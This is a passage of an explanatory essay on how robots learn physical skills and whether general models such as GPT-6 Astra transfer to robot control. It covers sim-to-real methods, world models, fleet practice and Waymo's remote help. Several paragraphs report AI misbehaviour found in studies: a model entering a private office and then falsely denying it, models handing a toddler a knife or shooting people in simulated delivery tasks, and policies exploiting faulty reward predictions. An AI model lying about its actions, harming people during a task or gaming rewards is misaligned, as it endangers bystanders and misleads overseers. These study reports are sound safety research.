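A walking robot mostly touches hard ground with feet whose dimensions its makers know, but a robot hand has to handle objects that nobody has measured, some of which bend. Kumar says engineers can simulate soft objects only slowly, and calls the technology "still very primitive".

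Small errors also matter more when a robot drives a tiny screw than when it walks. A robot that places its foot slightly wrong can correct itself with the next step. According to *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a report from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the tip of the screwdriver has to be within a millimetre of the right place, and it is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip. At that distance, a one-degree error in the wrist moves the tip by 1.7 millimetres.

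Rewards for some tasks are also hard to define. A formula can measure how far a robot has walked, but a formula for whether a kitchen is tidy is much harder to write. Kumar suggests that a large general model might judge such tasks, but warns that reinforcement learning will exploit any weakness in the model. In the worst case, people would have to label everything.

Robots can still learn some hand skills in simulation. With the same adaptation method, a robot hand learned to rotate objects weighing between 5 and 198 grams, a task whose physics and reward are both fairly simple.

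### Vedder's forecast

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicted that robots will follow the same path as language models. Those models first learned by imitating text, which left them prone to confident errors and to mistaking correlations for causes. According to Vedder, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code then removed most of these faults.

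Robot models still learn by imitation, from demonstrations and from operators who step in when something goes wrong, and they remain unreliable. Vedder thinks it is untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is good enough, so robots will have to improve through reinforcement learning. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the way to do this is "real to sim to real", in which engineers copy a real task into a traditional simulator, train the model there and return to the real robot.

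His account of language models is somewhat too favourable, since some models trained with verifiable rewards began to guess more often without becoming more accurate. But his proposal directly addresses the lack of practice, because a simulator can be restarted and a program can check whether the plug is in the socket.

The simplest way to copy a real task into a simulator is to fit the simulator's settings to recorded movements. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* gives the rule:

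choose *e* to minimize Σₜ |*x*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *e*)|²

Here *x* is the recorded position, *u* is the command, *f* is the simulator's prediction and *e* stands for unknown settings such as friction. Suppose a simulated block with friction 0.3 slides 12 centimetres after a push, and the real block slides 9. Sliding distance is inversely proportional to friction, so a setting of 0.4 fits. But if the real block was slightly sticky and the simulator doesn't model stickiness, the fitted friction will include the effect of the stickiness, and the simulator will give wrong predictions for other pushes.

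The best evidence for this approach so far comes from World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The company reconstructed several tasks as simulations and trained policies without real-world training data. Real robots then routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged cables, and moved test tubes, doing each task for an hour without help. These tasks involve soft or delicate objects, which simulators used to handle badly. However, World Labs does not report success rates or the number of runs, so it may have shown only its best results. It also says that a traditional simulator alone was not enough and that it added a generative model, so the work supports only part of Vedder's prediction.

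World Labs also used simulation to compare policies for passing a cube from one robot arm to the other. It tested each policy in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, with the cube in unfamiliar positions in half of each set. The policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. With 50 real trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 simulated trials. The simulator can therefore reveal differences that the real tests are too small to confirm.

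Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that it takes a lot of work to simulate the properties that determine whether a robot succeeds. If every new task needs weeks of this work, building simulations will become the new bottleneck.

### Levine's case for real data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in the essay *Sporks of AGI* that simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but can't replace it. Such substitutes help only where the behaviour they teach also works on the robot. As models improve, they get better at distinguishing substitute data from real robot data, so less of what they learn from the substitutes carries over to the robot. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information it could have used.

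One reader replied that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before facing strong opponents. That seems a fair objection to relying on real data alone, but Levine claims only that real data can't be left out.

Levine expects deployed robots to supply the data. He told Patel in 2025 that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can collect experience and improve from it, and that the date to watch for is when this cycle starts. The cycle can start sooner if a company defines the robot's job more narrowly. His colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg also prioritize real-world deployment, according to Sequoia Capital, an investor in their company.

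Physical Intelligence sells robot models and World Labs sells simulation, so neither is neutral about how robots should practice. World Labs tests its policies on real robots, so the two companies disagree less than you would think from their slogans. It is still unclear how much of the practice has to happen on real robots.

### Simulators learned from video

Engineers can also train a simulator instead of writing one. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the camera images that will follow a robot's movements. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes how to test a policy inside one. The policy receives a real starting image and chooses movements, and the world model generates the images that should follow. The policy then uses those images to choose its next movements. At the end, a person or another model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

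A model that generates video can simulate cloth without anyone writing equations for it, but it may produce a convincing video of the wrong outcome. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) argues that tests should check whether different movements lead to correspondingly different results, because realistic images are not enough.

Several groups measured this in 2026 by comparing predicted success rates with real ones:

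- *PlayWorld* (2026) gave each policy 20 real and 50 simulated trials and found a correlation of 0.88.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983.

The higher figure comes from an easier test. The world model received the first image and the movements that the policy had made on the real robot, so the policy never had to react to generated images. Recorded movements can also reveal the result, because a robot that reaches for a cup twice probably missed it the first time.

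A world model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be inaccurate. If three policies succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in reality, and 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in the world model, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 20 percentage points too high. These predictions are good enough for choosing the best policy but not for deciding whether it is safe to use. The errors tend to be overestimates. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were.

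According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause is that world models often show a failed grasp as a success. The paper compares world models' predictions with results from a conventional simulator. Based on a line fitted to the results for earlier models, a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed nearly all of the overall bias.

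World models can even rank robot policies in the wrong order. They generate each image in several refining steps, and using fewer steps saves computing time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two steps, some world models reversed the real ranking of two robot policies, while others ranked them correctly.

Training a policy in a world model is riskier than testing it there. The model in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) predicts a reward along with the video, so a policy can practise without a robot or a human judge. But if the model predicts success for a certain kind of failed grasp, training will favour that grasp, just as it favours hiding a part from a faulty camera. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that policies may exploit such errors and concludes that world models can't replace measurements of physical outcomes.

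### Learning from real attempts

Real machines make no errors about physics, but practice on them is slow. Physical Intelligence's method for getting the most out of it is called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied it to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model trained on robot data that turns camera images and instructions into movements:

1. The VLA learns a task from demonstrations and then attempts it on real robots. People label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
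2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Attempts that end in failure get a large penalty.
3. The value function scores each movement in the records. Movements that improved the robot's prospects enough get the tag "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The VLA trains on all the records, good and bad, together with their tags. When it works, it always receives the positive tag, so it produces the kind of movement that helped.
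5. The improved VLA makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The calculation is the same as for the realigned pump shaft, except that each step subtracts 1 point. If the value function predicts 100 more steps as the robot reaches for a cup, and 60 when the robot is holding it ten steps later, the advantage of those ten steps is 100 − 60 − 10 = +30. This turns a single label at the end of an attempt into a score for every movement, without the group of attempts that GRPO requires.

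Amin and colleagues tested it on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. On espresso and the harder laundry task, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the harder laundry one. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

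The researchers also tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. The robot needed far fewer because it already folded shirts fairly well and had to correct only one mistake, with the same orange shirt in the same starting position each time.

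### Faster and larger practice in 2026

Physical Intelligence's next method, RL tokens, keeps the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the model's movement commands during the most delicate part of a task. A robot learned to insert an Ethernet plug with 15 minutes of practice. Half of its insertions were then faster than any that a person had demonstrated by remote control.

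Other groups have pooled the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 robots for four hours. On long tasks such as making tea and packing shoes, the policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the group's own version of RECAP. This score gives partial credit for steps that needed a second try, so it is not the share of tasks completed.

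*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with up to 96 robots. They learned by imitating their own successes. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of images from shortly before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and practised those more often. Two robots that had not taken part in the training then made 120 attempts at each task:

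| Task | Robots used for practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

People who operated the robots by remote control succeeded about 17 percentage points less often on average. With only eight robots, practice made the policies for the stool and the phone packaging worse, perhaps because there were too few successes to learn from.

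This is strong evidence that robots can become reliable at a fixed task through real practice, but weaker evidence that the method is better than RECAP, which the researchers ran for only one round.

### Who marks the attempts and resets the scene

When robots practise, people still do much of the work that a computer does in mathematics. Amin and colleagues state that RECAP depends on people to label the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene. The 96 robots needed no corrections during their practice, but operators labelled every attempt and reset the scene. All the robots stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch. Training on the Ethernet plug took two hours, and resets and other overheads used up seven-eighths of that time.

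Some of this can be automated. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a system called ENPIRE that checks whether its robots have succeeded and resets itself after a failure. Coding agents read the logs and improve the training programs. This approach should work for tasks where success can be checked by camera and a robot can undo the result, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable, but not for tasks that can't be undone, such as making an espresso.

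### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator lets an AI restart a task and have the result checked automatically, but only where the outcome depends on physics the simulator includes. That is enough for practicing the removal of a bearing, because engineers can measure the parts and vary the friction, but not for practicing the decision whether to stop the pump.

Suppose the engineers build a simulated plant in which pumps with this vibration have a 5% chance of failing before the weekend. With the earlier costs, a system that practises on a million of these pumps will learn to keep them running. If the engineers enter 10%, it will learn to stop them. The system learns the engineers' number very precisely but gets no evidence about real pumps. To estimate the real chance of failure, the engineers would need records of pumps that the plant left running despite the vibration, and the plant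 has none.

Randomising the failure rate across simulated plants helps a little. If the simulator also includes the oil test, the system can learn that the test is worth buying. But it can't learn a real plant's failure rate as quickly as a walking robot learns about the floor, because it takes dozens of surviving pumps to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

A simulator also can't determine what people want. For example, it can compute which way a collar faces, but a person had to decide that it should face up.

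Simulation covers a rare event only if the event acts through something the engineers varied, as oil acts through friction. If the simulated pump cannot catch fire, a billion attempts will not produce a fire. Learned world models have a similar weakness, because rare events seldom appear in the videos they learn from. Real machines encounter rare events only as often as they happen. If something goes wrong once in 100,000 hours of work, 96 robots each working seven hours a day will encounter it about once every five months.

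## Whether general models transfer to physical tasks

The robots in the last section learned from attempts or demonstrations on real or simulated robots. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that takes in text and images, and within weeks people were using it to control robot arms without further training. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm and a set of brushes. Its paintings improved over five attempts, and the last was surprisingly good.

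The premise that skill gained on checkable tasks does not transfer to other tasks is at least too strong if a model known for code and mathematics can also handle objects it has never practised on. This conclusion depends on how well the model handles those objects and on what it was trained on.

### How a language model moves a robot arm

Until recently, language models were poor at physical tasks. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several models control of simulated and real robots. On one simulated benchmark, the models got through more and more of the steps but finished only 0% to 5.5% of whole tasks.

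That figure comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, who ran the most careful early test of Astra. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and gave Astra 50 attempts at each. An attempt went like this:

1. The model received three camera images, the positions of both arms and a written description of the task and its scoring.
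2. It reasoned, then chose where one or both grippers should go, at what angle, and whether they should open or close. It could also give up.
3. Ordinary software, with no learning in it, worked out how the joints had to turn and rejected impossible targets.
4. The arms moved, and the model received new images and the gap between where it had sent each gripper and where the gripper had ended up.

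The model could repeat this up to 100 times per attempt. It had no ready-made command for picking something up, so it had to choose every movement target itself.

Astra completed 22.5% of its attempts, more than any of the 40 specialized robot policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.9% with the same software. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the robot policies:

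| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would be ahead, 23.7% to 20.4%. The robot policies also didn't get the written descriptions that Astra had.

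The results on individual tasks are more informative than the ranking. Astra often fails at a task even when it seems to have worked out what to do. It arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, a task no robot policy ever completed. In another task, based on mahjong, the robot had to take the tile that matched an opponent's. Zhang and colleagues show Astra choosing the right tile, but it failed all 50 attempts, while the best robot policy succeeded 90% of the time. When building a tower, Astra knocked over the blocks already standing as it reached for the next one.

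### Results on real robots

Tests on real robot arms show the same split. Robocurve, a group that tests robot policies, tested Astra on putting a red block in a bowl and fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports 19 successes in 20 trials for the block and 2 in 20 for the puzzle piece. With so few trials, the true rates could be from about 75% to nearly 100% for the block and from about 1% to 32% for the puzzle piece, but these ranges are still far apart. The puzzle piece has to line up with its slot and slide in without jamming, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

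The largest set of real trials comes from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company. Its Ember-0 benchmark has 480 trials, 30 for each of 16 tasks, all using a two-armed robot. People label the steps, failed grasps and collisions. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in 41.2%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 3 percentage points.

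The biggest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, which went from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the shirt in 143 earlier trials. Cloth and rope are hard to handle because they change shape with every touch, and this robot had no sense of touch.

Performance also depends on how people connect the model to the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on a two-armed robot, with 20 fixed scenes per test. In the harder test, the robot had to find a named object among three and put it in the correct one of two containers. When Astra wrote a conventional control program in advance, the robot succeeded in 30% of scenes, and most failures occurred because the program had not allowed for odd shapes such as clamps. When Astra looked at the camera images and chose the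 movements itself, the robot succeeded in 90%. When Astra had only text descriptions and a menu of set movements, the robot succeeded in 25% of scenes on an easier test. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells training data, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what a model can do without that data.

Comparisons of general models with VLAs and other specialized policies have had mixed results. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, cites an Nvidia study in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated benchmark, against 51.0% for specialized models. *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot policies that work from a few demonstrations, includes a pilot test on a real robot in which Astra got the same ten demonstrations as the paper's own policy. Astra planned well, but the researchers concluded that policies built for robots still have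 the advantage in physical execution.

The newest models also do better in simulation, though unevenly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. They practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code they had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

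### What retries and demonstrations add

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* may understate what Astra can do, because its step limit cut off attempts that were still making progress. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on 12 benchmarks after letting it study the demonstrations that engineers normally use to train robot policies and write itself notes and small programs. It also let Astra take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, the higher limit roughly tripled the success rate, to 81.9%.

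About three-quarters of the attempts that were unfinished at the normal step limit succeeded with more steps. When a movement failed, the model noticed and tried something else, without anyone resetting the scene. The robot that had memorised twenty doors could not do this and kept pushing the same stuck door. The extra steps helped most with precision tasks, where a near miss usually leaves the object within reach.

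Demonstrations that closely resembled the test raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks with a simulated humanoid. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example from a different layout of the same task, its overall success rate fell. The two results are compatible, because one example is much less to work from than a full training set, but they suggest that the model doesn't reliably learn a physical skill by watching it once.

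*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also covers eight real set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid. On these robots, demonstrations were expensive to collect, and safety rules and mechanical limits meant that the model could no longer easily raise its success rate by taking more steps. The model also often had trouble telling whether it had succeeded or which part of the task remained, and it could not reliably recover from a mistake with lasting effects.

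### Seconds and dollars per movement

Astra must pause to reason between movements. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that one round of reasoning takes 18.56 seconds, which would leave time for about two decisions in the 37-second cycle of a loading job at a BMW plant. On Ember-0, the average wait fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 with GPT-6.2 Astra, still far too slow to catch a falling object. In one attempt to have Astra control a walking four-legged robot 50 times a second, it kept going for only five seconds.

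Costs vary a good deal with the task:

- Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Robots*, gives $0.94 per run for Astra in Robocurve's test, and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1.
- Toropov paid about $5 per attempt to have Astra sort objects.
- In a case that 虎嗅网 describes, putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55.
- On the hardest tasks of a leading real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes about one in ten, at roughly 30 minutes and $115 per completed task, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

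The last figure includes the cost of failed attempts, so a single attempt costs about $12. Playground, which ranks robot policies, calculates that the best model will finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about $12 each, if progress continues for a year at the pace since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The first projection is based on only three months of progress.

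To get around the delay, a fast policy can propose movements for the general model to check. 虎嗅网 reports that success rose from 5.83% to 25.83% when Astra reviewed a VLA's proposals before the robot carried them out. A humanoid can similarly use a fast controller for balance while Astra decides what the hands should do. Researchers disagree about whether this division of work will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to both reason and act well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought such models would remain too slow to handle sudden changes and too big to run on the robot, which would need its own small model in case the connection failed.

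### Where the skill came from

If Astra learned nothing from robots, its ability to move an arm must come from text, pictures, code and practice with computers. The premise that such skill does not transfer would then be false, at least for movement. Both reports on 虎嗅网 take this view and state that Astra needed no robot-specific training.

Vedder disagrees. According to his essay, Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind whose pretraining included predicting both first-person video filmed by people and recordings of people operating robots by remote control. He cites Robocurve's test as evidence of Astra's skill, but the test did not examine what the model had learned from. If he is right about the data, Astra's results show that a general model can learn robot skills along with everything else, given suitable recordings. That would make the results weaker evidence of transfer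 and consistent with Levine's argument that real robot data can't be left out.

Playground suggests another possibility, that AI companies have been tuning their newest models specifically for robots. If the tuning used reinforcement learning in simulators, the training method, rather than skill at mathematics or code, would have carried over to physical tasks.

OpenAI's public remarks don't establish whether its general models transfer to physical tasks. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's best at using computers, and its president, Greg Brockman, praised GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on robots. The company had the means to collect robot data. It leased a large site for robotics in March 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and it had a robotics team until November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the company then moved those researchers to other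 teams as its general models began to run robots.

Steady progress on individual steps could explain the sudden 25-fold rise in success on RoboDojo from GPT-5.5 to Astra, even without special training. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 62% of the time, it finishes 0.8% of tasks. At 86% per step, it finishes 22%. The earlier models' results fit this pattern, since they made progress on individual steps while still finishing almost no tasks.

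In Playground's comparison of 21 language models, those that are better at coding usually control robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This suggests some general ability behind both, though larger models with more training data may simply do better at everything. However, the newest leaders control robots far better than their coding scores predict. On Playground's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of beating a rival by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above its predicted score, which multiplies its odds by about nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above, which triples them. Allowing for general intelligence scores as well hardly changes these gaps.

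Google's Gemini 4 Carbon codes nearly as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, with an average percentile of 84 against 86, but its robot rating is close to the trend. Coding skill alone therefore doesn't explain why the leaders' robot ratings are above the trend. Playground notes that public results can't identify the cause, but training on robot data or in robot simulators seems the most likely explanation.

Even so, some of Astra's ability must have come from elsewhere, since it did not learn to solve equations from recordings of robot arms. The specialized policies, which had learned from robot data, moved more precisely but still failed at nearly all the tasks where the hard part was understanding what to do. So knowledge from text and images does transfer to choosing a physical goal, whatever else was in the training data. Whether fine movement also transfers is much less certain.

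### Good judgement in text, worse in a robot

Choosing a sensible goal is easier when someone has described the situation in words. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested this with the five latest generally available Claude models. It presented six everyday scenarios both as written hypotheticals and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulations they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse.

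Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest kind of Claude model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates do not reflect how often failures would happen in real use. An ordinary kitchen might produce none in a thousand runs. But the comparison between text and simulation uses the same models and situations, so it is good evidence that a model's answers about a situation don't show how it will act in that situation. Anthropic, which builds the models, also had little to gain from the result.

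The two failures probably have different causes. A written scenario states that there is a knife and that the person asking is a toddler. A robot has to discover both facts through its camera, remember them and connect them while steering. This is a mild form of missing context, because the facts are in the room but the model doesn't take them in. The office case is harder to explain that way, and better perception would not fix it, since the model had at least a suspicion and still gave a false report.

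A model may also fail to refuse when the danger is obvious. In Robocurve's RoboHarm test, three models controlled real two-armed robots and repeatedly received five deliberately hazardous instructions. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were general models, and the third was a specialized robot model. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task.

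Models differ a great deal in how they handle physical tasks, which suggests that training can help. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. Their only instruction was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. When a man was beating a worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 never shot anyone in any scene.

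### What a block in a bowl cannot test

Most of the robot tests have a goal visible to the model and a result that arrives within minutes. In the humanoid benchmark, for instance, the dishwasher task succeeds when the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are clear of it. These tasks test perception, planning and movement well, but they seldom require the model to decide whether the dish should go in the rack at all, or whether some fact it hasn't observed would change that decision.

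A few tests do include missing information. Two of the Ember-0 tasks require the robot to find a hidden marker pen and to follow an instruction on a concealed red note. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on these as well. Several testers also saw GPT-6 Astra move a camera on one arm to get a better view of the other arm's work. RoboDojo's written instructions had suggested this, so in that test the model may not have found the approach unaided. In all these cases, the model has detected that information is missing, and the robot can get it with a short movement.

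*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a prototype for more realistic tests. People state the tasks as they would at home, the model gets no demonstrations, and the simulated world keeps changing while the model plans its actions. Under these conditions, Astra lost track of side effects, such as a refrigerator it had left open, and couldn't work out how unfamiliar mechanisms operated. Its plan was sometimes out of date by the time it acted because the scene had changed.

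None of this extends to deciding what to do about the vibrating pump. A robot with Astra's abilities could probably take an oil sample if told to, and perhaps suggest the test itself. But it would not have the failure rate for this factory's pumps, and other factories' rates may not apply. O'Shei reports a similar point from Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, who said that companies whose robots work on factory floors collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce.

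### Habits learned from mathematics and code

Transfer could also be indirect. Even if a model learns nothing about pumps from mathematics, practice on checkable problems might train it to check its first idea, try another approach when one fails and look for missing information.

Vedder's claim that reinforcement learning largely eliminated confident errors in language models concerns the first of these habits. He reasons that imitation rewards bluffing because a confident guess looks more like a correct answer than an admission of ignorance does. In reinforcement learning, a model that can't correct its own false statements scores far worse than one that can.

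That is plausible for the reasoning within an attempt, and it fits the way DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to recheck its steps. It doesn't follow that the model will be honest about its final answer. Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

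*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 90% with a penalty of 9 points. So the effect on calibration should depend more on how the reward scores wrong answers and refusals than on whether a computer can check the answers. Tu and colleagues' mixed results for the Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 fit this view better than they fit Vedder's.

The robot results are encouraging about models' ability to try another approach when one fails. Astra recovered from most of its unfinished attempts on RoboDojo once it had more steps. Code is a likely source of this skill, since programmers constantly run something, see it fail and change it. But nobody has isolated the cause, and the skill could equally have come from the robot data that Vedder describes, because people who operate robots by remote control also fumble and try again.

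Whether a model learns to look for missing facts probably depends on the kind of checkable problem it trains on. Contest questions supply every fact needed, so they give a model no practice at this, and the models in *QuestBench* were poor at it. In software tasks, the cause of a fault is often in a file that nobody mentioned, and a model that doesn't look for it will fail the tests. Training on such tasks rewards searching for context, and the habit could well carry over to searching a factory's service records.

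A coding agent's habit of checking whenever it is unsure would carry over less well to inspections that are slow or disruptive. The agent can open another file in a moment and do no harm, so it has little reason to consider whether looking is worthwhile. If a maintenance system treated a pump the same way, it would stop the production line and open the bearing every time it was unsure.

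## Whether the ability is required, or the task can be arranged to avoid it

A plant could avoid most of this difficulty by installing a second pump beside the first. The maintenance system would switch to the spare at any odd noise. Production would continue, so a mechanic could open the noisy pump without hurrying. The system would need neither the service record nor an estimate of the chance of failure, because a needless switch would do almost no harm. But the plant would have to buy a pump that stands idle most of the year.

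When people call the ability to decide well under these difficulties a requirement, they may mean any of these claims:

- No AI can do useful work in the physical world without it.
- A general-purpose AI, one that takes on almost any job in almost any place, needs it.
- An AI can do without it but works better with it.

The claim that all useful work requires this ability is too strong. About 5 million industrial robots are in use, doing single jobs such as spray-painting cars (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What "Safe Robot" Means*). Machines that repeat fixed movements arguably aren't AI. Driverless taxis are a stronger counterexample, because they run on trained models and give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Their operators have made the task easier, but a taxi still needs some of the ability, because it has to allow for a child hidden behind a parked van or a cyclist who may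 turn.

### Seven ways to make a decision easier

The difficulties are missing context, chance, and rewards that nobody can check. Designers have several ways to reduce them:

| Arrangement | Effect on the difficulties | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed surroundings, such as a fenced-off painting station | Removes most missing context and much of the chance, and makes results easy to check | The machine is useless elsewhere, and a new product may mean rebuilding the station |
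| A limited area of operation | Removes some missing context, because people can survey the area first | No service outside it, and a new survey for every extension |
| Reversible actions | Makes trial and error affordable, which provides feedback | Rules out surgery, drilling and much else |
| A safe default, such as pulling over | Removes none of them, but limits the loss when the system is unsure | Lost service, and stopping has to be safe |
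| Extra sensors | Supply missing facts, including some whose effects had looked like chance | Purchase, upkeep and false readings |
| A short list of permitted choices | Limits the worst result and makes it easier to compare the system with experts | No help for anyone who needs something else |
| A person to call | Supplies missing context if the person knows more, and a judgement where there is no reward | Wages, delay and human error |

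Several of these arrangements work mainly by making mistakes less harmful. None of them shows what the other action would have led to in a particular case, but when mistakes do little harm, it is practical to try both actions on similar cases.

### Driverless cars and their helpers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses most of these arrangements. It maps its service areas in detail, fits its cars with cameras, radar and laser sensors, and has remote assistance agents on call. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A car sends a specific question, an agent answers, and the car can accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

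For the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, staff asked seven companies how often their cars request remote help, and all of them refused to answer. Waymo's figures do set an upper limit on the average amount of help per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet gives more than 400,000 rides. Even if the agents were never idle, they could give an average of less than 1.8 minutes of help per ride.

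The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally driven past a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it wrong information. A car that requests help because it lacks a fact has trouble detecting that the answer is wrong.

### How the safety comparison works

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers as follows:

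1. It counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that US regulators require.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It adjusts that rate to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.
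5. It multiplies the result by its own mileage, which gives the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
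| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |

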